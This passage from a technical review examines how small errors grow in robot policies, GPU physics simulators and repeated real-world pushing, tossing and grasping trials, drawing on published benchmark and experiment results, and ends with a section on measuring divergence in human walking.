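There is less evidence on manipulation. Several recent benchmarks add errors to the commands of robot arms, but they report only success rates and don't measure Lyapunov exponents or track the gap between disturbed and undisturbed runs. Most of them also disturb the commands throughout the episode, so they cannot isolate the effect of a single small error.

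The policies in these tests are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Without noise, the model π0 succeeded in 96.0% of episodes. With action noise equal to 2.5% of the range of possible commands, it succeeded in 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely.

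Success also depended on the type of error. In a wider comparison, π0 succeeded in 63.5% of episodes with uniform noise, 31.4% with Gaussian noise, and only 23.0% with a constant bias in the commands. A constant bias keeps pushing the arm in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel over many steps.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a single mistake can take the arm into situations its training data did not cover, where it makes further mistakes. According to the theory they cite, such errors accumulate with the square of the episode length, which is much slower than exponential growth. The success rates alone are not enough to confirm either pattern, because a gripper that shakes as it closes around the rim of a bowl may miss even if no earlier error has grown.

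Training can make a policy somewhat more robust. Guo and colleagues trained the model on the most harmful action errors they could compute, together with disturbed images and instructions. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 42.3% under a constant bias, but only from 31.4% to 36.0% under Gaussian noise.

Some researchers conclude that actions are more fragile than images, instructions or surroundings, but *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a different ranking with seven models on the same tasks. Across three levels of severity, the models kept an average of 60.8% of their normal success rate with disturbed actions, 55.4% with disturbed images and 54.0% with errors in the robot's readings of its own position.

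The two studies use different scales, so the ranking depends partly on what each counts as a mild or severe disturbance. But noise also did less harm in the second study. The published averages imply that its seven models kept about 64% of their normal success rate under action noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At those levels, π0's results from the first study would give at most about 52%. Differences in the models or in the form of the noise could explain the gap.

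Delaying commands reduced success more than randomly replacing some of them with zeros. Delays of one, three and five steps reduced success to 47.7% of normal on average. At five steps, the seven models kept between 15.7% and 44.5% of their normal success. Replacing 5% to 20% of the commands with zeros reduced success to 70.2% of normal. A delay shifts every command in the episode, while occasional zeros leave most commands unchanged.

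Chen and colleagues paired every disturbed episode with an undisturbed one from the same starting state, but the scores they report are averages. A disturbance could therefore change the outcomes of many episodes without changing the success rate, if as many failures became successes as successes became failures.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that manipulation models of this kind were most vulnerable to changes in camera viewpoint and the robot's initial state. It too measures success after a disturbance, not how quickly two nearly identical runs separate.

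Guo and colleagues also tested π0 on a real robot arm, where they altered the motor calibration and interfered with the communication line. The arm had completed all its tasks when undisturbed, but with these errors in its actions, the gripper moved imprecisely, failed to grasp the bowl and sometimes knocked it over.

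## Physics simulators given the same inputs

Comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one is informative only if repeating the undisturbed run would give the same result. Young and Pugeault, and Rahn and colleagues, used deterministic simulators, which meet this condition. Many newer simulators run thousands of copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor (GPU), and some of them return different results for identical inputs.

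### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most physical quantities as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format in GPU simulation, keeps about seven. After each addition, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Two numbers give the same sum in either order, but three may not:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

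100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The bracket in the second line should equal −99,999,999. Single-precision numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the result to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

A program that always adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same answer. On a GPU, many threads may each calculate part of a sum and add it to the total as soon as they finish. The order then depends on which threads finish first, which can change from run to run. Programmers can enforce a fixed order, but this often makes the program slower.

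The forces on a robot rarely cancel as completely as in this example. One single-precision addition usually has an error of at most 6 parts in 100 million. At the walker's exponent of 0.16 per control step, an error of that size would take about 104 steps to grow to 1. Double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, would extend this to about 230 steps, still well short of a 1,000-step episode.

### How a contact solver enlarges a rounding error

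At each step, a simulator lists the contacts between bodies and then solves for forces that keep the bodies apart and obey the law of friction. The force at one contact affects the forces at neighbouring contacts, so many solvers go through the list repeatedly, making smaller and smaller corrections.

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of GPU simulators, identifies several places where a rounding difference can change the course of this calculation. One is the order in which the solver corrects the contacts, which affects the forces if the solver stops before it has fully converged.

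A tiny numerical difference can also determine whether a simulator activates a constraint. Suppose the simulator adds a contact when the gap between two bodies is below 0.1 mm. If one run computes a gap of 0.0999999 mm and another computes 0.1000001 mm, only the first includes a contact force.

The stopping test can have a similar effect. Suppose the solver stops once a pass through the list changes no velocity by more than 0.0001 m/s. If the largest change is just below this limit in one run and just above it in the other, only the second run makes another pass. That pass may change a velocity by nearly 0.0001 m/s. A rounding difference of 0.00000001 m/s can therefore grow about ten thousandfold in one step. At the walker's average rate, that growth would take 58 steps.

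This growth comes from the algorithm, because a real cube has no stopping test. But once the difference exists, a physically sensitive impact amplifies it like any other error.

### Sixteen copies of one collision

GPUSimBench measures the combined effect by simulating a steel ball that rolls down a 20-degree slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes. The ball weighs 178 g, and each cube weighs 5 g and is 2 cm wide. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues ran 16 copies of the scene in parallel and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. They repeated this ten times in each of seven simulators, with fixed random seeds and no deliberate variation.

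To compare two copies, they paired each cube in one with a cube in the other, choosing the pairs that minimized the average horizontal distance between paired cubes. Any cube could be paired with any cube in the other copy, so two cubes swapping places didn't count as a difference. To compare two runs, they first pooled the cube positions from all 16 copies of each run, which gave 432 positions per run.

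| Simulator | Average difference between copies (cm) | Average difference between runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 |
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 |

A value of 0.00 means less than 0.05 mm. In Isaac Lab, the cubes in two supposedly identical copies ended up about two cube widths apart on average.

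Madrona's figures are not comparable with the others because its friction was too weak in this scene. The cubes did not slow down reliably and ended up about 2.1 m from their positions in real trials. While cubes keep sliding, a small difference in speed produces a growing difference in position.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences between copies to GPU threads adding numbers in different orders. They give Isaac Lab and ManiSkill as examples, both of which use Nvidia's physics engine, PhysX. But if unpredictable thread timing determined the order, the positions should also have varied from run to run. That variation should have been visible, since the copies were more than 4 cm apart on average, but the sets of 432 positions from each run matched to within 0.05 mm.

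Whatever made the copies diverge in these two simulators must therefore have repeated in every run. The engine may process each copy in a different order, with those orders fixed across runs. The copies' locations could also matter if they stand side by side in one simulated world. Single-precision numbers are about 0.000007 mm apart near 8 cm, where the stack is centred, but about 0.001 mm apart near 10 m. A copy 10 m from the origin would start with slightly different rounded positions, which would be the same in every run. Moving a single copy to different locations would test whether location matters.

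In MuJoCo Playground, by contrast, the 16 copies in each run matched, but results differed between runs. Independent timing noise in each copy does not explain this either. A cause shared by the whole run would fit better, such as a compiler that arranges the calculation differently each time the program starts. Apart from Madrona, only MuJoCo Warp varied both between copies and between runs, as would be expected from random scheduling.

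The zeros for MJX and Genesis show that these simulators repeated their results, but the collision could still be sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Young and Pugeault's nearly identical walkers diverged in a simulator that also repeated its results exactly. GPUSimBench did not measure how much the cubes' final positions would change if the ball were moved slightly.

All the results come from one contact-rich scene run on one computer with an Nvidia RTX 5070 GPU. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues caution that the variability may differ with other GPUs, drivers and simulator versions.

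### Rounding noise in a falling racket

*PhysLDM* (Zhang, Xu and Pan, 2026) trains a neural network on data from a GPU simulator to predict how soft objects move. In an appendix, the paper tracks the divergence over time between five simulated drops of a soft tennis racket, all run in that simulator on the same GPU from byte-identical inputs.

After the first step, the runs differed by at most 0.02 mm. Before the racket landed, the differences reached 3% of its size, mostly in the strings, while its centre of mass differed by less than 1 mm. After impact, the runs separated quickly and the racket settled into visibly different poses. The largest final distance between matching points on the racket was 442 mm. Across all ten pairs of runs, the largest difference in each pair ranged from 10% to 51% of the racket's size, with a median of 21%.

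The first difference, 0.02 mm, is already more than 300 times the single-precision rounding error for a one-metre coordinate. The calculation must therefore have enlarged the rounding error within one step, well before the racket hit the ground.

Zhang, Xu and Pan tested whether the divergence depended on this kind of noise by rotating the racket slightly at the start, by between 0.00000001 and 0.01 radians. The final difference was of similar size across this million-fold range. They conclude that the racket has several possible resting poses and that even a tiny disturbance can change which one it reaches.

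The smallest rotations are weak evidence for this. A rotation of 0.00000001 radians moves the end of a one-metre racket by no more than 0.00001 mm, far less than the solver's noise after one step. The appendix does not describe switching that noise off, so these runs might have diverged just as much without the rotation. Rotations above about 0.00002 radians are more informative because they exceed the initial noise. In that range, making the rotation up to 500 times larger did not increase the final difference.

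Zhang, Xu and Pan call the behaviour chaotic, but a racket that comes to rest does not fit the long-run definition of chaos used for the walkers. It is more like a walker that starts near the edge of its basin of attraction.

It was also an extreme case. When Zhang, Xu and Pan ran 300 other scenes twice each, the median final difference was 1 mm for objects about a metre across. The final difference, averaged across the object, exceeded 1% of the object's size in 71 scenes, 5% in 23 and 10% in four. In the diverging scenes, the two runs agreed to within a millimetre until the object touched the ground. Thin, branching or hollowed soft objects diverged more often.

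These runs lasted just over a second, and objects dropped from the stated heights would take about half that time to land. The counts therefore cover only about half a second of contact, much less than a typical walking or grasping episode.

When a simulator produces different outcomes from the same inputs, a prediction that averages them can be wrong for all of them. In one scene, a soft key fell in different directions in two runs. A network trained to minimise squared error predicted a pose between the two simulated poses. Another network, which generated several possible outcomes, produced poses close to both simulated ones.

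### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can repeat an episode exactly and still get the physics wrong. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors with SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step and flags contacts where an object starts moving faster than the robot or gravity could make it move.

Most of the experiments used RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX. In one episode, a robot controlled by a policy called LingBot-VA places a can in a basket and lets go. During a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot is touching it. An object would have to fall about 25 m to reach that speed. The can flies out and the benchmark records a failure.

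PhysX calculated that the can was 27.5 mm inside the basket's wall, when the two pieces involved were 21 mm apart. It then removed the false overlap in one 4-millisecond step. Across 99 such events in this task, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm, and covering that distance in one step requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

Zhou and colleagues traced the false overlap to one constant in the code. PhysX looks for the closest points of two shapes with GJK, an algorithm that works through a series of simpler shapes, including triangles. An almost flat triangle causes numerical trouble, so PhysX 5.3.1 rejects a triangle with sides ab and ac if

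|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. The left-hand side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², whatever its shape. Even a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm fails.

The small pieces of a thin basket wall produce such triangles. When the program rejects one, the search can stop early and return points that are not the closest. A later calculation then measures from the wrong side of the wall piece and gives a false overlap as deep as the actual gap plus the thickness of the piece.

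PhysX 5.4.0 uses 2⁻⁴⁶ instead, which lowers the smallest accepted area to about 0.06 mm². Zhou and colleagues recalculated 20 false contacts outside the simulator. All 20 appeared with the old constant and none with the new one, while four real overlaps kept their correct depth.

### How many failures were the simulator's fault

SimuGuard detected ejections of this kind in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five tasks that involve putting objects into containers, and in 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. The detector was fairly reliable on the can task, where human reviewers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. But on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags that reviewers checked were real errors.

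RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the objects' exact positions, had the same problem. Of 22 failed demonstrations on the can task, 16 contained an ejection.

An ejection in a failed episode did not necessarily cause the failure. On the five container tasks, 19 of LingBot-VA's successful episodes also contained an ejection, and in some of them the can landed back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed all 59 episodes with an ejection, using the same robot commands but limiting how fast PhysX could push the ejected object out of an overlap. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes, and of the 19 successes, 10 became failures. The same limit changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an ejection.

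These replays changed 31 outcomes but raised the success rate only from 83.1% to 87.3%, because new failures offset many of the new successes. About half of the 40 original failures failed again with the recorded commands. A policy that could react to the corrected physics might have done better.

Zhou and colleagues also corrected the constant and ran new episodes in which the policy could react. LingBot-VA's successes on the five tasks rose from 89 to 98 out of 100, and episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to zero. A second policy, HyVLA, improved from 269 to 290 successes out of 300. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 719 times out of 780 with the corrected constant and 721 times without it, so the correction mattered mainly for thin-walled containers.

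### Replaying an episode exactly

A changed outcome can be attributed to one intervention only if everything before that intervention is identical. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and replays the recorded motor commands, starting at the first physics step. In 96 recorded failures, totalling 2.42 million steps, every number it tracked matched the original to the last bit. Another 25 episodes matched exactly on a different computer.

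Starting from a state saved mid-episode would be faster, but PhysX does not reproduce the same motion this way once bodies are touching. The engine starts each contact calculation from information kept from earlier steps, which the saved positions and velocities do not include. Restored runs drifted millimetres to centimetres apart in SAPIEN, the simulator that RoboTwin runs on. In Isaac Sim, which also uses PhysX, they were 0.2 to 1 mm apart after 500 steps.

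A simulator's full state therefore includes the solver's stored information as well as the robot's positions and velocities. MuJoCo, the physics engine that LIBERO uses, has the same problem as PhysX. SimuGuard reproduced all 400 LIBERO episodes exactly when it restored the solver's starting guess, but none of the 33 it tested without restoring it.

The timing of an intervention matters too. When Zhou and colleagues made the can ten times heavier from the first step, 17 of the 21 failures with an ejection became successes, but so did the only two failures without an ejection. The added weight altered the whole episode, so these replays could not isolate the effect of the ejection. When they changed the weight only 0.1 seconds before the first ejection, 14 of the 21 failures became successes, compared with 18 when they limited the separation speed instead.

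Exact replay also helps explain why the results of ordinary evaluations differ. Zhou and colleagues ran the can task three times with LingBot-VA and counted 23, 24 and 20 successes out of 30. Of the 37 starting scenes in these runs, 15 led to success in some runs and failure in others. Since the recorded physics repeats exactly when the commands do, these differences probably come from the policy, which samples its actions at random.

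### Different engines and time steps

Two engines can also produce different results because they model contact differently. PhysX normally removes an overlap between rigid bodies within one step, whereas MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and spreads the correction over several steps.

Settings mattered as much as the choice of engine when Zhou and colleagues compared PhysX and MuJoCo. They placed the can in the basket at 300 positions, most of which overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. With RoboTwin's settings, PhysX threw the can out from 91% of these positions, but from none when they limited the separation speed to 0.1 m/s. MuJoCo threw it out from 5% with its default settings and 42% with stiffer contacts.

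In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX, using new measures of performance on the numerical problems typical of robotics. According to *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, MuJoCo did best on the robotics tests and gaming engines did best on the gaming tests, but no engine was clearly best overall. Erez and colleagues had also developed MuJoCo. Every engine has changed since the comparison, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

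A year later, in *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, Chung and Pollard tested whether small changes in the starting conditions produced predictable changes in the result in Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE. An engine can pass tests of numerical accuracy and still do badly on this test if the contact itself is sensitive to small changes.

Changing the time step can change the outcome even within a single engine. *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulated a robot with a gripper and a stacked tower, and increased the time step until the results were no longer valid. Webots gave valid results with steps of up to 48 milliseconds, PyBullet up to 7 and MuJoCo up to 3. In Gazebo, gripper control was already unstable at 2 milliseconds. When the step was too large, the tower could collapse near the end of the simulation,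 even with the same robot and blocks.

These limits apply to the solver settings in that comparison and do not rank the engines by accuracy. A body moving at 3 m/s covers 12 mm in a 4-millisecond step but only 3 mm in a 1-millisecond step, so changing the step size changes where the engine first calculates a contact. In a sensitive scene, this can change the rest of the episode.

### Telling sensitivity, rounding noise and solver error apart

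Repeating a run with the same starting state and recorded commands shows whether the simulator adds its own noise. Each repeat should start from the beginning in a fresh process, because a restored state may lack information the solver had stored. If the results differ, the difference between runs after the first step indicates how large the noise is. The final difference is less useful because it also includes the effects of later amplification.

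If repeated runs match exactly, researchers can measure sensitivity by making a small change to the starting state or to one action. Trying several sizes of change helps show why the runs separate. Under exponential growth, a smaller change takes longer to produce a visible gap. A jump at the same step for every size suggests a sudden switch, such as a contact that occurs in only one of the runs. In a simulator with noise, this test works only for changes larger than the noise. The results of the racket experiment would be more informative if they included when the runs separated as well as how far.

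Experiments with noisy simulators or random policies also need a comparison between undisturbed runs. Two evaluations of LingBot-VA across 40 RoboTwin tasks shared 675 starting scenes, and the outcome differed in 46 of them (7%). The evaluations used different software and some different hardware, but nobody deliberately disturbed the robot. So if 7% of outcomes changed after a small action error, that would be weak evidence that the error caused the changes.

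Matching repeats do not rule out solver error, because a simulator can repeat the same faulty calculation. The contact was false, since the engine reported an overlap between two objects that were apart. The 10-gram can also gained about 2.4 joules in one step, with no robot touching it to supply the energy.

Smaller time steps, stricter stopping tests and a second engine provide further checks on whether the sensitivity is physical. Each will change individual runs of a sensitive system, but if the sensitivity is physical, the average rate at which small differences grow and the proportion of falls or drops should settle as the calculation becomes more accurate. If failures disappear when one constant changes, as they did for the thin-walled basket, the solver is the more likely cause.

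Solver error and sensitivity can also occur together. In the episode with the can, the false contact appeared only because the engine had stored a particular intermediate result five steps earlier. When Zhou and colleagues cleared the stored results just before an ejection, by writing the can's unchanged position back into the simulator, the ejection disappeared in 6 of 9 episodes. A tiny change in an action could plausibly also determine whether the can ends up in the basket or on the floor, but only in the simulator, because a real basket cannot push on a can that isn't touching it.

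## Repeated trials with real objects, robots and people

A simulator can replay an episode bit for bit, but nobody can return a physical robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state. *CLIFT* (2026), which fine-tunes policies for a humanoid robot, notes that small differences in object placement, lighting or hardware wear can make a task considerably easier or harder.

Repeated physical trials show how much outcomes vary when an experimenter tries to keep everything the same, but they don't directly show why. Suppose a robot pushes a block many times and the block's final positions differ by 10 mm. The pushes may have magnified starting differences of 0.5 mm twentyfold. The surface may have worn between trials, making each push slightly different from the last. Or the cameras may have misread where the block stopped. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters need to record each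 starting state, the condition of the surface and the accuracy of the sensors.

### The same push 2,000 times

Yu, Bauza and colleagues (2016) automated such an experiment in *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed*. An industrial robot arm pushed flat steel shapes across a surface with a steel rod while a motion-tracking system recorded the shapes' positions. In one test, the arm gave a 9 cm square block the same push 2,000 times on each of four surfaces: the hard plastics ABS and Delrin, plywood, and rubbery polyurethane.

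The rod touched one side of the block halfway between the middle and the end, then moved 15 cm in a straight line at 2 cm per second. The block turned by roughly 70 to 80 degrees as it slid. Its final position had a standard deviation of 3.4 mm on Delrin, 5.5 mm on ABS, 8.1 mm on plywood and 11.7 mm on polyurethane. On ABS, the final positions formed at least three clusters, as if the same push had several possible outcomes.

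The tracking system was accurate to about 0.5 mm and the rod's position to 0.1 mm, so measurement error explains little of this spread. Changing friction is a more likely cause. When Yu and colleagues slid the block over new surfaces 100 times, the friction coefficient fell by 22% on Delrin, 14% on ABS, 11% on plywood and 2% on polyurethane. Friction also varied from place to place. On polyurethane, it was about 1.5 times as high in some directions as in others.

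If friction fell uniformly, the block would still follow the same path in such a slow push, because the rod supplies whatever force it needs to keep moving. Uneven wear would change the path because one part of the block would then drag more than another. Yu and colleagues suggested that simple models could treat friction as partly random.

### How much of the spread was chance

In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) traced much of the spread to how the robot reset the experiment. After each push, the arm dragged the block back near the centre of the surface but did not restore its orientation. The next push was the same relative to the block, but it moved the block across the surface in a different direction. Friction on these surfaces varied with direction, so the block's path bent according to its initial direction of travel.

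For each surface, Ma and Rodriguez fitted a curve that predicts the block's motion from its starting orientation alone. The table compares the standard deviation across all pushes with the curve's typical error. Displacement here means movement along the axis on which the block travelled furthest.

| Surface | Rotation, all pushes (degrees) | Rotation, remaining (degrees) | Displacement, all pushes (mm) | Displacement, remaining (mm) |
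|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyurethane | 4.53 | 1.14 | 11.39 | 1.56 |
| Plywood | 4.74 | 2.07 | 8.57 | 3.39 |
| ABS | 3.21 | 2.99 | 5.31 | 3.21 |
| Delrin | 1.28 | 1.28 | 3.21 | 1.61 |

Starting orientation explains about 94% of the variance in rotation on polyurethane and 81% on plywood, but only 13% on ABS and none on Delrin. It explains more of the variance in displacement on these two hard plastics, 63% on ABS and 75% on Delrin. Most pushes on the hard plastics began from nearly the same orientation, so orientation could account for less of the variation. Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining scatter there mainly to wear, because the block slid over the same tracks hundreds of times. These percentages measure how well the curves fit the recorded pushes, not how well they would predict new ones.

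The clusters also came largely from the resets. Pushing the block and dragging it back formed a loop in which each starting orientation led to the next. On ABS, the block settled into one orientation for about 150 pushes, then into another for the rest of the run. Because some starting orientations recurred more than others, so did some final poses. Ma and Rodriguez drew starting orientations from the recorded distribution and passed them through the fitted curves. The resulting histograms of rotation closely matched the measured ones, except for an extra lump on ABS that they attribute to severe wear.

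This loop could remove differences as well as preserve them. Ma and Rodriguez simulated the plywood experiment with direction-dependent friction, starting the block in six orientations 60 degrees apart. In every case, the block turned to a stable orientation within 50 cycles, much as a good sequence of tray tilts brings an object to one pose. The real block on plywood, however, stayed near one orientation for a while, then made a full turn and came back to it.

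So an experiment can repeat the robot's motion very accurately and still leave out part of the starting state. In this case, leaving out the block's direction on the table made a fairly regular process look random.

### Which pushes are predictable

The size of the spread also depends on where and how the robot pushes. In *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing*, Bauza and Rodriguez (2017) used the same apparatus to repeat each of more than 300 pushes 100 times. The pushes differed in point of contact and angle, and each was only 1 cm long. Some left the block in nearly the same pose every time, others left it in scattered poses, and a few produced separate groups of poses.

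The standard deviation was generally between 10% and 40% of the expected motion, and it could differ tenfold between pushes. The same ranges of contact points and angles gave noisy results on different surfaces, which suggests that the geometry of the push matters as well as the material. For example, a single rod pushing a block from behind cannot keep it straight, because if the block turns slightly, its centre moves off the line of the push and the block turns further.

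Bauza and Rodriguez trained a statistical model that predicts the average motion for each push and how uncertain that prediction is. The model's normalised squared error was 0.37, compared with 0.72 for a standard physics model. A simpler version that assumed equal uncertainty for every push scored 0.38, so estimating uncertainty separately for each push hardly improved the predicted motion, but it is useful for choosing which pushes a robot should avoid.

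The model assumes a bell-shaped spread at each moment, which fits poorly when a push has two or three separate outcomes. It also describes motion relative to the push, so it treats any effect of the block's direction on the surface as noise.

Even with that effect included, most of the difference between pushes can be predictable. In *Omnipush*, Bauza, Alet and colleagues (2019) used a rod to push each of five objects 2,500 times, and trained a separate neural network for each object. The networks' typical error was equivalent to 3.6 mm, while the motion varied by 21.9 mm from push to push. This means that at most about 3% of the variance could not be predicted from the rod's position and direction. The pushes were 5 cm long and slow, so friction stopped the object almost as soon as the rod stopped.

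### Tossed cubes and a landing robot

A tossed cube may land on a face, an edge or a corner, and it keeps moving after the first contact. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table with simulations in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet. They adjusted the friction, stiffness and damping in each simulator to match the recordings as closely as possible. They then ran every simulation from the measured starting state and compared the whole toss with the recording.

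The cube's average position error over the tosses was about 1.4 cm in Drake, 1.5 cm in Bullet and 2.5 cm in MuJoCo. Its average orientation error was 16.5 degrees in Drake and Bullet and 21.7 degrees in MuJoCo. Acosta and colleagues fitted and scored the simulators on the same data, but with only three adjustable parameters, the simulators were unlikely to overfit 550 tosses.

The standard deviation of the orientation error was about 20 degrees in each simulator, at least as large as the average error, because the simulators got a few tosses badly wrong. Drake and Bullet made the cube rebound too little, which usually made little difference. Occasionally, though, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces.

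All three simulators failed to reproduce some tosses. Acosta and colleagues found no property that cleanly separated these tosses from the others, but many involved friction at an edge or corner. A cube tipping over its edge can fall either way, so a small error in its speed could change which face it lands on. An inaccurate law of impact would also cause errors at that point. A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the fitted values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet, which gives reason to suspect the contact models.

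Each toss had its own starting state, whereas the 16 physical trials in GPUSimBench repeated a single collision. The toss errors therefore don't show how often repeating one real toss would produce a different face. To investigate, one could simulate each bad toss many times, shifting the starting state by no more than the measurement error. If the simulated cube sometimes landed on the correct face, sensitivity could explain the failure. If it never did, the contact model would be the more likely cause.

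Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, using the motor torques recorded on the real machine. Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced the main motion of the landing, with larger errors when Cassie came down on the backs of its feet. The comparison covered only 50 milliseconds around the first impact, which is long enough to test a model of landing but too short to show if small differences later affect whether the robot falls. Testing that would require repeated landings, each followed until the robot stood still or fell.

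### The same policy on the same layout

The pushes ran in open loop, whereas a learned policy reacts to what happens during the trial. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how often the outcome changed when a real robot repeated the same task. A low-cost arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, with two red balls nearby. Cowling used ten fixed layouts and put the balls back by hand before each episode.

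Cowling tested a trained policy on the ten layouts and later retested it on the same layouts, repeating this comparison twelve times in all. The outcomes differed in 40 of the 120 pairs of episodes. About 44 pairs would have differed if each episode's outcome had been independent, with a chance of success equal to the policy's average success rate across the two runs. One Diffusion Policy, a type of policy that generates actions by refining random noise, succeeded on seven layouts and then on only two when Cowling retested it six days later.

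An earlier result on a layout only weakly predicted the next one. Excluding two policies that never succeeded, a success was followed by another success in 39 of 56 cases, and a failure was followed by a success in 23 of 44. A robot that succeeds once on a layout may therefore have been lucky.

Physical sensitivity is only one possible reason that repeated trials end differently. The policies that Cowling tested twice were Diffusion Policies and versions of π0.5, a successor to π0. Both kinds start from random numbers, so they can choose different actions even when the camera images are identical. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) finds that taking the best of up to five sampled attempts greatly improves the success of a Diffusion Policy, so good actions were often available that a single run missed.

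Hand placement and changing light added further variation. Record-keeping was a smaller problem. Cowling checked every score against the recordings and found contradictions in 27 of 1,340 episodes. But in two blocks of ten episodes, the layouts appear to have run one place ahead for several episodes, which would affect comparisons between layouts.

Running the same ACT policy twice on these layouts would have been a cleaner test, because ACT usually adds no randomness after training, but Cowling did not do this. Of four ACT policies trained separately on 100 demonstrations each, three succeeded on all ten layouts and the fourth on seven. The balls were placed no more exactly in these episodes than in the others, so small differences at the start need not change the outcome when a policy has learned the task well. Four ACT policies trained on only 12 demonstrations failed in 39 of 40 episodes,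 which is just as repeatable. Between these extremes, small differences may matter more, as they do for a walker near the edge of its basin of attraction.

The recordings also show that outcomes separated mainly at the grasp. With 25 or more demonstrations, the better version of π0.5 got the ball between the gripper's jaws in 37 or 38 of every 40 episodes, but kept hold of it for two seconds in only 28 to 31. Across the four working policies, 89% to 97% of the balls that the arm carried for two seconds reached the basket, so earlier differences in the ball's position mattered little once the grip was firm. Cowling did not measure the gap between paired runs, so it is unclear whether that gap grew steadily before the grasp or opened suddenly as the jaws closed.

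### What larger evaluations leave out

Other recent evaluations run more trials but report less about each starting layout. *CLIFT* uses the same starting layouts for every policy and runs 100 trials per task, but reports only the average success rate. An average of 70% could mean that the robot always succeeds on 70% of layouts or that it succeeds 70% of the time on each. Only results for each layout would distinguish difficult layouts from unpredictable ones.

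In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), operators varied the objects' positions within set ranges but did not record the positions, so no one can later analyze whether nearby positions led to different outcomes. Most combinations of task and policy had 30 trials, enough to detect only large differences.

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials that share an operator or run one after another may not be independent, so the number needed could be higher.

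To test the effect of a tiny action error on a real robot, an experimenter needs a baseline of undisturbed runs, just as in a noisy simulator. A third of Cowling's paired episodes changed outcome even though nobody had deliberately altered anything, so the baseline would need many pairs. The experimenter would also have to fix the policy's random numbers.

### Divergence in human walking

Researchers cannot make a person repeat a step from almost the same posture. Instead, they look for similar moments within one long recording. *The Maximum Lyapunov Exponent During Walking and Running* cites Dingwell and Cusumano, among others, for using Lyapunov exponents in this way. *The effects of arm swing amplitude and lower-limb asymmetry on gait stability* uses a typical version of the method:

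1. Record the velocity and rotation of the trunk over 125 strides.
2. Represent each moment by 12 numbers: six velocities and the same six velocities a quarter of a stride apart. The delayed values stand in for parts of the body's state that the sensors miss.
3. Match each moment with the most similar moment elsewhere in the recording.
4. Follow both moments forward and measure the gap between them.
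5. Average the logarithm of the gap over all pairs. The slope of this curve over the first half-stride is the short-term exponent.

Some studies measure the slope over a full stride instead. The review *Quantifying Dynamic Balance in Young, Elderly and Parkinson's Individuals* also describes a long-term exponent, which uses the slope from the fourth to the tenth stride. Researchers usually take a smaller exponent to mean a more stable gait.

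Healthy people can have positive short-term exponents and still walk without falling. One reason is that the recording contains new disturbances at every stride, whereas Benettin's method follows two simulated runs without adding any. *The Effects of Rhythmic Sensory Cues on the Temporal Dynamics* describes the exponent as the rate of divergence under natural disturbances and errors in muscle control.

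Suppose a walker halves every error at each stride, as the rimless wheel does, but each stride also adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If two strides start 0.1 mm apart, the original difference shrinks to 0.05 mm after one stride, but the two new errors make the typical gap about 1.4 mm. After another stride the gap is about 1.6 mm, and then it levels off.

The gap has grown fourteenfold in one stride even though the walker corrects errors well. The walker's short-term exponent would be strongly positive and its long-term exponent close to zero, while λ as defined for simulated walkers would be ln 0.5, or −0.69 per stride. A longer recording would contain closer pairs and so produce a larger initial jump, which is a good reason to analyse the same number of strides from every person.

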